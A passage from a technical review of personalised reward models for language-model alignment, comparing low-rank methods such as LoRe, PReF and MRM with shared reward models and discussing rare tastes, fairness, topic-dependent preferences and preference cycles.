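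The covariance of the seen users' estimated weights includes estimation error, so we should subtract the average error covariance before using the result as Σ. If we know something about the new user, we can also replace w̄ with a prediction from their features, as in LoCo-RLHF, and then correct it using their answers.

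## Do low-rank reward models predict real people better than one shared model?

Low-rank reward models predict simulated users' choices much better than one shared model does. For real people, other teams have measured gains of at most one or two percentage points since LoRe appeared, and some comparisons have found no gain.

A low-rank model may predict people better than a shared model because its user weights capture individual differences in preference, or because its training produces a better estimate of what everyone likes. Only the first reason would justify asking each user questions, and most published comparisons don't separate the two.

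### Simulated users

Bose and colleagues simulated each PersonalLLM user with a weighted average of the benchmark's ten reward-model scores, using non-negative weights that sum to one and were drawn at random for that user. For each prompt, the user prefers the response with the highest average to the one with the lowest. The simulation had 1,000 seen users with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 new users with nine each. The table gives held-out accuracy over both groups, in per cent.

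| Simulated users | Pretrained reward model | One shared model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse | 77.3 | 86.4 | 93.8 |
| Moderately diverse | 77.9 | 87.5 | 94.1 |
| Similar | 83.2 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Every user's rewards are a weighted sum of the same ten reward functions, so the reward matrix has rank at most ten. The users' weights lie on a simplex, as LoRe assumes, and the users make no mistakes when choosing. LoRe therefore fits a model of nearly the same form as the one that generated the data.

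The most diverse users fall into roughly ten types, because each follows one of the ten reward models almost exclusively. Their squared weights add up to 0.99 on average, where 1 means copying a single reward model and 0.1 means weighting all ten equally. A few answers are therefore enough to tell these users apart, as with PReF's 84 simulated users. Even in the group that Bose and colleagues call "near uniform", the average is 0.55, so a typical user follows only one or two reward models.

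LoRe still had to imitate ten reward models using only linear functions of another reward model's embedding, and it did this well. But it did not beat a shared model when the VRF team ran their own version of the test. For the most diverse new users, Bose and colleagues had reported 93.3 per cent for LoRe and 86.4 for the shared model, while the VRF team got 88.6 for LoRe and 90.5 for the shared model. Even when we know that the preferences are low-rank, the outcome depends on how well each team fits both models.

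Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate PRISM's participants from their profiles. Responses selected with PReF for a simulated user beat unpersonalised ones 76.7 per cent of the time after five answers from that user, and 80.2 per cent after ten. Personalising responses by prompting with the instructions that participants had written for their own chatbots, instead of using PReF, gave a win rate of 61.9 per cent.

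These simulated users probably disagree more than the real participants would. Shenfeld and colleagues kept only controversial prompts and rewrote one response in each pair to suit a randomly chosen user. They also told the language model to ignore which response was better in general and consider only which was better for this user, which removes much of what a shared model could predict.

### Published results for real annotators

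Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on two datasets of human judgements, TL;DR and PRISM. For TL;DR, they kept the 40 annotators who had compared at least 50 pairs of summaries. They treated 20 as seen users, with 100 or 150 training comparisons each, and the other 20 as new users, with 50 each. The PRISM test used 643 seen and 643 new users, with an average of fewer than four training comparisons each.

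On TL;DR, with 150 comparisons per seen user, LoRe was 66.5 per cent accurate and the shared model was 63.7 per cent accurate. On PRISM, the figures were 71.0 and 62.5 per cent.

On PRISM, LoRe did surprisingly well for new users. With fewer than four answers from each, it scored 71.0 per cent, ten points more than the shared model. PAL, which also learns weights for each user, scored 70.8 per cent for users in the training data but only 59.0 per cent for new ones. By the calculation in the previous section, four random answers make a factor worthwhile only if the variance of its contribution to the reward gap is greater than 1, which would require users to disagree strongly.

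Part of LoRe's lead on TL;DR may come from a poorly fitted shared model. When the training data grew from 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons, the shared model's accuracy rose from 60.0 to 63.7 per cent and LoRe's lead fell from 5.6 points to 2.8. The shared model has 4,096 weights, so in general it can fit all of those comparisons perfectly, including the careless choices. Its accuracy on new choices then depends heavily on penalties and on when training stops.

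### The fault in LoRe's released code

The code released with LoRe put brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected responses. A reward model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. This also worked on held-out comparisons because the same code had prepared them.

Before fixing this fault, Eldagla and colleagues measured a held-out accuracy of about 98 per cent. They then formatted both kinds of response in the same way and removed 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because those turns had no rejected response. Accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained reward model's.

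They found a second fault in how the code got the pretrained model's reward direction. It loaded the network without its scoring head and used a column of numbers from an internal layer instead. LoRe has an optional penalty that pulls the factors towards the pretrained direction, and with this fault it would have pulled them towards an unrelated direction. The fault also made the pretrained model an unreliable baseline.

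We don't know how much of the published result these faults explain. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence in which LoRe's developers attributed the difference in accuracy to the preprocessing. But the published accuracy on PRISM is 71 per cent, not 98. The brackets also mark rejected responses the same way for every user, so the shared model should have benefited as much as LoRe, yet it scored only 62.5 per cent. The released code may differ from the code used for the published table, or the fault may have affected only some of the data. Either way, we shouldn't rely on the ten-point gain unless it also appears in correctly formatted data.

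### Other teams' comparisons

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRe with a shared model on the same two datasets, using 1,287 PRISM users and 40 TL;DR annotators, and averages the results over 20 random splits into seen and new users. The shared model scored about 64 per cent on PRISM, so the paper's data can't have contained a formatting difference that gave away every answer. The VRF paper reports a separate comparison on PRISM.

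The table gives accuracy for new users, in per cent.

| Comparison | Data | One shared model | LoRe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | +10.0 |
| VRF's developers | PRISM | 60.2 | 59.7 | −0.5 |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | 64.2 | 63.1 | −1.1 |
| Bose and colleagues | TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 60.0 | 66.2 | +6.2 |
| Cai and colleagues | TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 67.8 | 68.6 | +0.8 |
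| Bose and colleagues | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 64.3 | 66.7 | +2.4 |
| Cai and colleagues | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 68.2 | 68.8 | +0.6 |

On PRISM, LoRe did slightly worse than the shared model in both later comparisons. On TL;DR, both models scored higher in Cai and colleagues' test than in the original, but the shared model improved much more. With 100 comparisons per seen user, the shared model gained 7.8 points and LoRe gained 2.4. LoRe's remaining lead of 0.6 to 0.8 points is no larger than the variation between random divisions, and every division involves the same 40 people.

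Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), uses two factors. It learns starting weights that work well for a user after one small adjustment to fit that user's answers, instead of starting each user's weights at random. It also gives more influence in training to users whose choices it predicts badly.

When both models used the same embeddings, MRM scored 64.9 per cent on PRISM, 0.5 points more than the shared model. On TL;DR it led by 1.0 to 1.2 points. Cai and colleagues mark a larger set of gains as statistically significant, but for those MRM used embeddings from a newer reward model. They don't report results for a shared model trained on the newer embeddings, so we can't tell how much of the extra gain comes from personalisation.

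Removing the emphasis on badly predicted users lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 64.9 to 64.5 per cent, compared with 64.2 for the shared model. Using more than two factors made no noticeable difference. The experiments did not include a version that keeps the trained model but leaves every user at the starting weights, which would have shown how much the users' own answers contribute.

On PRISM, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of users was 37.9 per cent for MRM and 36.1 per cent for a version without the learned starting weights. Scores below 50 per cent suggest that these users have unusual tastes, but some users will score badly by chance. If a model predicted everyone with 65 per cent accuracy and each user had 15 test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 43 per cent. To find users whom a model really predicts badly, we should identify them with one set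 of comparisons and measure their accuracy with another.

### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues measured directly how much the personal weights contribute, by fitting Reward Basis Decomposition and then setting every personal deviation to zero.

They took 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. They held out 20 per cent of the conversation turns for choosing the settings and another 20 per cent for the final test. They fitted models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 factors, each from five random starts.

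The pretrained reward model predicted 64.0 per cent of the test comparisons correctly, compared with 67.0 per cent for Reward Basis Decomposition and 60.8 per cent for LoRe, using the corrected data. LoRe did much better on its training comparisons, predicting 99.5 per cent correctly, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5 per cent. With one factor, LoRe is a shared model, and this version scored within 0.4 points of the pretrained model. Adding factors made LoRe less accurate.

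This doesn't show that Reward Basis Decomposition is a better model than LoRe, because Eldagla and colleagues tuned its penalties on these data and ran LoRe without a penalty. The more important comparison is between the full model and its shared part alone. The difference was 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across the fits. The paper is inconsistent about whether the personal part helped or hurt, but the difference is only about six of the 9,010 test comparisons.

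The penalty on personal deviations could have suppressed real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues repeated the fit with nine penalty strengths, including zero. The personal part made no reliable difference at any strength. It also didn't help when they kept only the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250.

They then fitted the model to 140 users and learned only personal deviations for the other 60. The shared direction scored 66.6 per cent on these new users.

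| Answers from each new user | Accuracy with personal deviation | Difference from shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Accuracy generally rose as users gave more answers, but it never reached that of the shared direction, which used none of their answers. Bose et al. and Cai et al. both cite rising accuracy as evidence that their methods adapt to new users. But accuracy can also rise because the first few answers made the predictions worse and later answers gradually corrected them. We have to compare the results with a good shared model to tell which happened.

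This test is weaker evidence against personalisation than it appears. If the penalty keeps everyone close to the shared direction during training, the data barely affect the other factors, which may stay near their random starting values. A new user could then have distinctive tastes that these factors can't represent.

The shared direction worked well for people whose choices were not used to fit it. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users in half and fitted a direction to each half. The direction fitted to the first half predicted the second half's choices with 67.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the one fitted to the second half.

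The shared direction worked less well across datasets. A direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8 per cent on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's 63.6 per cent in the same test. The shared direction therefore reflects features of the dataset, such as its prompts, instructions or responses, as well as what people generally like.

### Could the test have missed personal preferences?

A method that cannot detect personal preferences would show no benefit from personal weights, so Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on data where they had deliberately introduced disagreement.

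On one split of the data from the 60 artificial users described earlier, a single shared direction scored 52 per cent and each user's own fitted direction scored 91 per cent. Over four repetitions, a user's own direction beat that of another user chosen at random by an average of 40 points. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the same difference was about zero.

The other test used PRISM's real responses and 15 comparisons per user. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction in the embedding and removed any information about it from the users' existing choices. They then divided the users into two groups and altered the embeddings so that one group preferred responses further along the direction and the other preferred responses less far along it.

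With the planted disagreement, users' own directions scored 88 per cent and a shared direction scored 57 per cent. Without it, users' own directions scored 54 per cent and the shared direction again scored 57 per cent. Fifteen comparisons per user can therefore reveal a strong disagreement, provided many users share it.

But the planted disagreement was very strong. In the weaker of the two versions Eldagla and colleagues tested, it shifted the difference between the responses' embeddings by half of that difference's usual length. If a difference vector of 4,096 numbers is spread evenly over all directions, its typical component along any one direction is 1/64 of its length, so the planted shift was 32 times as large. Real disagreements might be much weaker. Because they tested nothing between this strength and zero, we don't know the weakest disagreement their method can detect.

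Both tests also used artificial users whose rewards were weighted sums of directions in the embedding, so a linear model could reproduce them exactly. If people disagree about something the embedding doesn't represent, such as whether a joke is funny, the method would miss the disagreement even though it passed these tests.

This is a real possibility because all the embeddings came from one network, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers trained to give each response a single score for everyone. Such training does little to preserve features on which people disagree. Eldagla and colleagues used only two human datasets, and the PRISM users had a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. They conclude that they found no reliable benefit from personal weights with their method, which is consistent with individual preferences that are weaker or take a different form.

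VRF's gains of 1.4 points on PRISM and 2.0 on TL;DR therefore don't contradict this result. VRF also learns from other users' data, so it could detect differences that separately fitted deviations miss. But its gain on PRISM disappeared without its special training loss, so we would need to predict each person's preferences with another user's weights to find out how much of the gain comes from personalization.

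### PReF's human study

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdocs in scientific and technical fields at Harvard and MIT. The factors came from simulated users, so only the weights depended on the volunteers.

Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two responses, and could choose either or neither. PReF used the choices on the first 15 prompts to estimate the volunteer's weights. For the last 15, one response was GPT-4o's standard answer and the other was a personalised revision that PReF had selected from many, as described earlier.

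The personalised responses won 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57.4 to 76.6 per cent). This is better evidence of usefulness than held-out accuracy because people judged new responses that the system had selected for them.

However, a personalised response might have won because it suited that volunteer in particular, because it suited this fairly uniform group of volunteers, or because GPT-4o improved the answer by revising it. Always revising the standard answer kept the two responses similar in content, but only the personalised response had a second draft. The study did not include revisions selected with another volunteer's weights or with the group's average weights, so it can't separate these explanations.

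Win rates varied a lot between volunteers. If all 420 choices were independent, the interval would be about 62 to 72 per cent. The published interval is wider, and if Shenfeld and colleagues calculated it from each volunteer's win rate, it implies a standard deviation of about 26 points between those rates. Chance alone would give about 12 points with 15 choices each.

The paper's histogram of 25 of the volunteers shows that some almost always preferred the personalised response while others were close to indifferent. PReF may have modelled some volunteers' preferences more accurately than others', or some volunteers may simply have liked revised answers more than others did.

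### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a well-fitted shared model. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single direction to PRISM by logistic regression and got 57.6 per cent accuracy. The shared part of Reward Basis Decomposition, also a single direction, got 63.3 per cent. This 5.7-point difference is larger than the gain attributed to personalisation in any later comparison on PRISM or TL;DR. The shared and personalised models should therefore use the same embeddings and the same number of tuning runs, with penalties chosen on validation data.

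We can test whether each user's weights are specific to that user by replacing them. We score each user's held-out comparisons with their own weights, a randomly chosen other user's weights, and the average weights. If users' own weights predict their choices no better than the other two, the model has learned nothing useful about individuals.

A study like PReF's could ask each participant to choose between two revisions of the same answer, one selected with their own weights and one with another participant's. If win rates varied as much as they did among PReF's volunteers, the study would need about 53 participants making 15 choices each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent.

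We should split the data into training and test sets by conversation rather than by comparison. When a user picks one of four responses, the choice gives three comparisons with the same winner. If two of them are in the training set, a model can predict the third by memorising the winning response. Splitting by turn, as Eldagla and colleagues did for Community Alignment, prevents this. But consecutive turns on one topic can still end up in both sets, and a model may then learn a user's topic instead of their preferences. When several people have judged the same prompt, their judgements should also stay in the same set, or a shared model can memorise which response was popular.

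To interpret a null result, we need to know what the method could have detected. We can plant disagreements of several strengths and report the weakest one the method recovers. It is better to plant them in the text, for example by making some responses more formal and simulating users who like or dislike formality, because this also tests whether the embedding represents the trait.

The test set must also be large enough to detect a small gain. If the personalised and shared models make different predictions for 10 per cent of comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.33 percentage points with 9,000 independent test comparisons. The test would then miss a real gain of half a percentage point about two times in three.

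## Which preferences do not fit a few factors?

The small gains in tests with real people could mean that most people want similar things from a chatbot, or that people differ in ways that a weighted sum of a few factors misses. Some tastes are rare, some people want a middle amount of a trait, and some tastes depend on the topic, on the other response in the pair or on the date. Adding factors helps in only some of these cases.

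### Rare tastes

Suppose that 95 of 100 users share one reward vector, a, and the other five share another, b, of the same length and orthogonal to a. The reward matrix has rank two, and its squared singular values are in the ratio 95 to 5, so the best rank-one approximation keeps 95 per cent of the sum of its squared entries. Many analysts would accept that fit, but the approximation uses a as its only factor and gives the five users a weight of zero.

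If the model predicts the 95 users' preferences perfectly and guesses at random for the other five, its average accuracy is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = 97.5 per cent. Some overlap between the two tastes raises accuracy for the five only a little. It is about 60 per cent if a and b have a cosine of 0.3 and response differences point in every direction equally often. The model can more easily fit users who want the exact opposite of the majority, because a negative weight on a reproduces their rewards.

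Choosing K by average error can also exclude the second factor. If b produces reward gaps with a variance of 4 for the five users, its variance over all 100 users is 0.2. This is below the threshold of 0.4 for users who answer ten questions, so the factor would be left out, and the five users would have an average squared error of 4.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to this example in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write film reviews using simulated preferences, 80 per cent from a group that wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent from a group that wanted short ones. Each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted. After training with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

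They also prove that the parameters of a single reward model differ from those that suit a particular group by at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the length of the feature vectors. The factor 1 − η is 0.5 for half the population and 0.95 for 5 per cent of it, so the bound less than doubles. It proves that one reward cannot suit everyone, but it gives little idea of how much worse small groups fare.

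In a second, more informative experiment, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers varied the number of users from each. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a single reward model. The last column weights each group by its size, as held-out accuracy normally does.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
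| 1 to 1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

The average is almost the same in the first and last rows, but the minority's accuracy falls by 28 points, to 42 per cent. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this drop. Chakraborty and colleagues instead report the unweighted mean of the two groups, which falls to 56.8. Since 42 per cent is worse than guessing, the two groups must have some opposite preferences, and a factor with signed weights could represent that part of their disagreement.

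They propose fitting one reward model per group without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, refits each model to its users, and repeats. In their experiments, every user was in the right group after four rounds. They then trained one language model for everyone, at each step raising the reward of whichever group was doing worst.

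When GPT-4 judged by the second group's standards, the resulting model beat the original language model 56 to 60 per cent of the time on three pairs of groups. Models trained with a single reward on ten-to-one data won only 45 or 46 per cent of the time. But the clustering used equal numbers from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal numbers, which reached 52 to 54 per cent. The experiment also does not show whether the algorithm would find a group that made up only one in 11 users.

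### Giving small groups more weight

Sampling two groups equally does not guarantee that a low-rank approximation will fit them equally well. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, applied principal component analysis to photographs of faces and found that it reproduced women's faces less accurately than men's. The gap was as much as 10 per cent of the total error with 20 components, and it persisted when they sampled men and women equally. One group may vary in more ways than another, or in ways that the components for the combined data do not capture.

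Fair PCA minimises the larger of two groups' losses. A group's loss is its average error minus the error it would have with the best components for that group alone. The two losses are provably equal at the optimum.

In the example with 95 and five users, fair PCA with one factor would choose a direction halfway between a and b. Every user would then lose half of their squared reward, and accuracy would be 75 per cent for everyone. This would raise the minority's accuracy by 25 points but lower the average from 97.5 to 75 per cent. A second factor would remove the conflict.

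Counting the five users more often would not produce this compromise. If we count each of them fewer than 19 times, the best single factor is still a. If we count them more than 19 times, it switches to b, and the other 95 users get a weight of zero.

Weighting is more useful when the model has enough factors but a penalty removes the weaker ones. If each reward vector has length 1, the singular values are √95 ≈ 9.7 and √5 ≈ 2.2. A nuclear-norm penalty that subtracts 3 from each would leave 6.7 and 0. Counting the five users four times each doubles the second value to 4.5, so 1.5 remains after the penalty. This weighting also gives more influence to any careless answers from those five users.

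For two groups, Samadi and colleagues' algorithm needs at most d + 1 components to do at least as well as the best fair solution with d. For k groups it may need d + k − 1. In practice, they solve the main part of the problem by repeatedly reweighting the groups and running ordinary PCA, usually 10 to 20 times.

*Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) presents a method that chooses components one at a time so that each adds the same loss for both groups. An analyst can therefore keep fewer components later without favouring one group. The method took less than three seconds on all the datasets tested.

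Both methods require us to know who belongs to which group, and people with a rare taste may share no recorded characteristic. We can still report accuracy for the worst-served users, as long as we identify them using different comparisons from the ones we measure accuracy on. If adding factors raises their accuracy, we need a larger K. If it doesn't, the embedding may leave out something their tastes depend on, in which case we need better features.

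### A middle amount

Many people like an assistant to be warm but not gushing. A reward that is a multiple of warmth can't represent this, because its highest value is always at one end of the scale. The ideal point model from earlier can. If user u's ideal set of factor scores is z_u, the reward is

−‖φ − z_u‖² = −‖φ‖² + 2z_u · φ − ‖z_u‖².

As in the earlier length example, the last term cancels out of comparisons, which leaves one shared factor and K personal weights. A model with K + 1 factors can therefore represent people who want middle amounts of all K traits.

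The table shows this for three users and three responses with warmth scores of 0, 2 and 4. The two factors are −x² and x, where x is the warmth score.

| Preferred warmth | User weights | Reward at 0 | Reward at 2 | Reward at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 6) | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The user who prefers a warmth of 2 likes the middle response best, and each of the other two is indifferent between the two responses nearest their own ideal.

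If some users care more than others about how far a response is from their ideal, the weight on −‖φ‖² varies between users, but this doesn't add a factor either. Using plain distance instead of squared distance would raise the rank, but it wouldn't change any user's ranking of the responses, because a smaller distance always has a smaller square. The model with K + 1 factors would still rank every pair correctly, though its probabilities would be wrong.

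The way to fit a preference for a middle amount is usually to use a better feature. A small neural network can calculate −‖φ‖² even if the embedding has no direction for it.

The number of factors grows much faster if each user has their own notion of distance. For example, one person may treat warmth and humour as interchangeable while another wants a particular combination of the two. With six traits, the model needs up to 27 factors, 21 for the squares and products of traits and six for the linear terms. Canal and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons each user must make then grows with the square of the number of traits, rather than in proportion to it as with a shared distance.

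### Where PAL goes further

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) develops two models from the ideal point idea, only one of which goes beyond an ordinary factor model. Both describe each user with K nonnegative weights, summing to one, on a set of shared prototypes.

In Model A, the prototypes are points in the embedding space, and the user's ideal point is their weighted average, a_u. A neural network f then transforms both the response and the ideal point, and the model compares them by squared distance:

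−‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖².

If f returns d numbers, the expansion above shows that the reward matrix has rank at most d + 1. The rank can exceed the number of prototypes because a user's weights enter through f, which need not be linear. For example, if there are two prototypes, a single number a describes each user, and f might turn it into (a, a²). The reward then has three factors, −‖f(x, y)‖² and the two outputs of f, whereas an ordinary model with two simplex weights has rank at most two.

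If users' tastes lie along a curve, Model A can describe them with fewer numbers than the rank suggests. Model A differs from w_u · φ and could need fewer answers from new users when w_u · φ would require many factors to describe the same tastes. Existing data make it hard to test whether people's tastes do lie along such curves. Chen and colleagues argue that rigid instructions to annotators have already removed much of the disagreement.

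Model B makes the ideal point depend on the prompt. Each prototype is now a function g_k that turns a prompt into a point, and the reward is

f(y) · Σ_k w_uk g_k(x) = Σ_k w_uk [f(y) · g_k(x)].

The expression in square brackets is a factor φ_k(x, y), so Model B is an ordinary model with K factors and simplex weights.

Other researchers' versions of PAL may differ in other ways. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a version that replaces the distance with a dot product between the response and the user's ideal point. That version is also an ordinary factor model, so its results are not evidence about distance models.

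### Tastes that depend on the topic

A user may want short answers about code and detailed answers about medicine. If everyone has this pattern or its opposite, one factor that scores brevity positively for code and negatively for medicine is enough. Brevity needs a separate factor for each topic only if people combine the two preferences in other ways, for example if some users want short answers about both.

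If the weights on K traits vary independently across C topics, a model needs K × C factors. With six traits and ten topics, each user has 60 weights instead of six. For the same number of random answers, the estimation error is ten times as large, because an answer about code no longer helps predict what the user wants from medical advice.

Tastes in different topics are probably related, though. Suppose the weights on brevity in ten topics have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 with one another. A general taste for brevity then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 82 per cent of the variance, and each of the other nine components accounts for 2 per cent. We can therefore use one factor for the general taste and add topic-specific weights, with a strong penalty that pulls them towards the user's general weight. With a correlation of 0.3, the general taste accounts for only 37 per cent of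 the variance, and we need many more factors and many more answers.

There is little evidence that individual people's weights change in this way. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the reasons for people's choices differed between subjects, but they combined many people's choices, so their result could reflect one pattern that everybody shares, which would not raise the rank.

Tastes that depend on the topic could also explain why some tests find no personal preferences. If a user prefers short answers on half of the topics and prefers long ones just as strongly on the other half, a single weight for brevity averages to zero. The model would then treat that user as indifferent to length, even though they choose consistently within each topic.

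We could test whether people need separate weights for each topic using people who have made many comparisons in at least two topics. We would fit each person's weights to one topic, then predict their choices in that topic and in the other one, using the same number of answers each time. If the predictions are equally accurate, separate weights are unnecessary. PRISM has too few comparisons per person for this test. Community Alignment is more promising, but a few dozen answers would reveal only strong topic-specific tastes.

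### Vetoes and limits

A user may reject any response that contains an invented source, however good the rest is. A linear reward can represent this veto by adding just one factor, for invented sources, with a large negative weight. If the other factors never differ by more than 3 in total, a weight of −8 leaves a reward gap of at least 5, and the user rejects the response more than 99 per cent of the time. But the usual penalties on large weights will weaken the veto, so the developer may need to exempt that factor or enforce the rule separately.

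A limit that varies from person to person is harder to capture with a few factors. Suppose each user accepts answers up to some length and rejects longer ones, so the reward is 1 within the limit and 0 beyond it. Suppose also that users' limits are spread evenly over the whole range of lengths. After we subtract each user's average reward, the kth component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the total squared size. The first component accounts for 61 per cent and the first six for 91 per cent, and it takes 12 to reach 95 per cent.

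These users differ in only one number, their limit. Twelve factors would require 12 weights per user to approximate what a different model could represent with that number alone, for example

r_u(x, y) = σ(s(T_u − length)),

where T_u is the user's limit and s sets how abruptly the reward falls. The model is still easy to fit if we know that length is what matters. If we don't, we have to learn both the trait and the limits, as PAL's Model A tries to do with its neural network.

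### Choices that form a cycle

All the preferences so far give each response a fixed reward for each user. People may instead attend to different things depending on what they are comparing. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020), a person looks only at the t features on which two items differ most and ignores the rest. The chance of choosing item i over item j is

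σ(Σ_k w_k(U_ik − U_jk)),

where U_ik is item i's score on feature k and the sum covers only those t features.

Suppose a user gives detail, warmth and humour a weight of 1 each, and attends only to the largest difference (t = 1). Three responses have the following scores.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The user judges each pair by the attribute on which the two differ most, and so prefers A to B for detail, B to C for warmth, and C to A for humour. Each preference has log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88 per cent.

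No reward function can represent this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so its accuracy on this user's choices can't exceed (88 + 88 + 12)/3 = 63 per cent. Adding factors doesn't help, because the factors and weights still combine into a single reward for each response.

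Cycles are evidence against personal reward models only if they occur within one person's choices. Suppose Ana ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The pooled choices form a cycle, but each person is consistent, and two factors are enough to represent all three rankings.

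Bower and Balzano's main evidence comes from 5,150 pooled comparisons in which people judged which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. In one trio of districts, A beat B 100 per cent of the time and B beat C 67 per cent, but A beat C only 70 per cent. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, A should beat C at least as often as it beats B.

But consistent people could produce exactly these figures if 67 per cent ranked the districts A, B, C, 3 per cent ranked them A, C, B, and 30 per cent ranked them C, A, B. Of the 48 trios that Bower and Balzano could check, 17 broke this stricter condition and none formed a cycle.

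Other results support their explanation more strongly. Earlier research on the same data found that most people agree about compactness, which leaves less room for differences between people. In four of the 20 pairs that people judged both directly and as part of a longer ranking, the majority choice reversed between the two formats. The researchers' model also predicted people's longer rankings from direct comparisons better than the ordinary model did on six of seven test sets. On one of these, its average correlation with people's rankings was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary model. On a second dataset, of shoes, the two models did about equally well.

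Psychologists and economists have looked for cycles within individuals' preferences. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites reports of them from 1969 to 2021, and two papers that question how common they are. Most of this evidence doesn't concern chatbot responses. To measure cycles in preferences between chatbot responses, researchers would have to show the same person all three pairs from many trios and repeat some of the questions, because careless answers also produce cycles. Someone who chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of trios on average.

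If everyone attends to the same features of a given pair, Bower and Balzano's model still has a low-rank form. Each user has K weights, and each pair has K differences, with the ignored ones set to zero. The table with one row per user and one column per pair therefore has rank at most K, even though no table of rewards could produce it. The fix here is to calculate the factors from the pair instead of from each response separately. If people also differ in which features they notice, the rank rises again.

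### Rank two is enough for a cycle

We can also write one user's preferences as a table with a row and a column for each response. For the cycle above, the log-odds that the row response beats the column response are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The three rows add up to zero, so the rank is two, as it is for a Bradley-Terry table. A higher rank allows more complicated cycles, but rank alone doesn't distinguish a simple cycle from a consistent ranking.

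What separates them is the form of the two components. In the general preference model that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each response has a vector of 2k numbers, arranged in k pairs. With one pair (p, q) per response, the log-odds that i beats j are

p_i q_j − q_i p_j.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the log-odds, as it should. If q is the same constant c for every response, the log-odds are c(p_i − p_j), which is the Bradley-Terry model. If q can vary, the model can also represent cycles. For example, if three responses are equally spaced around a circle, each one beats the next. With enough pairs of numbers per response, the model can represent any table of log-odds.

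It also takes little compute to use. A network computes one vector for each response, so comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 100 runs. A model that reads two responses together has to run once for every pair, which takes 4,950. Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on a dataset they built to contain cycles, where a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a drawback of this flexibility. With one pair of numbers, the model can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. On the circle, a response beats only those in the half-turn ahead of it. If one response beat every member of a cycle, they would all lie in the same half-turn, and responses in one half-turn can't form a cycle. Longer vectors can represent such a winner for some cycles, but for any fixed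 length there are cycles for which they can't.

This matters because some responses are better than others by almost any standard. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic part:

log-odds = r_i − r_j + cyclic part.

A response with a high enough reward then beats every member of a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, this hybrid improved accuracy by 1.23 per cent with one small language model. The gain is small, and because the hybrid models the whole population, the gain could equally reflect disagreement between people or cycles in individual people's preferences. To find out which, we would have to compare the hybrid with an ordinary model that has separate weights for each person.

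A cyclic model also changes the objective for training a language model, because there is no reward to maximise. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the preferences as a game between two players, each trying to produce the preferred response. In our example, the solution is to give A, B and C a third of the time each, a mixture that no alternative beats more than half of the time. A random choice among the three is an odd result for a user who just wants a good answer, but it fairly reflects the choices they made.

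### Tastes that change over time

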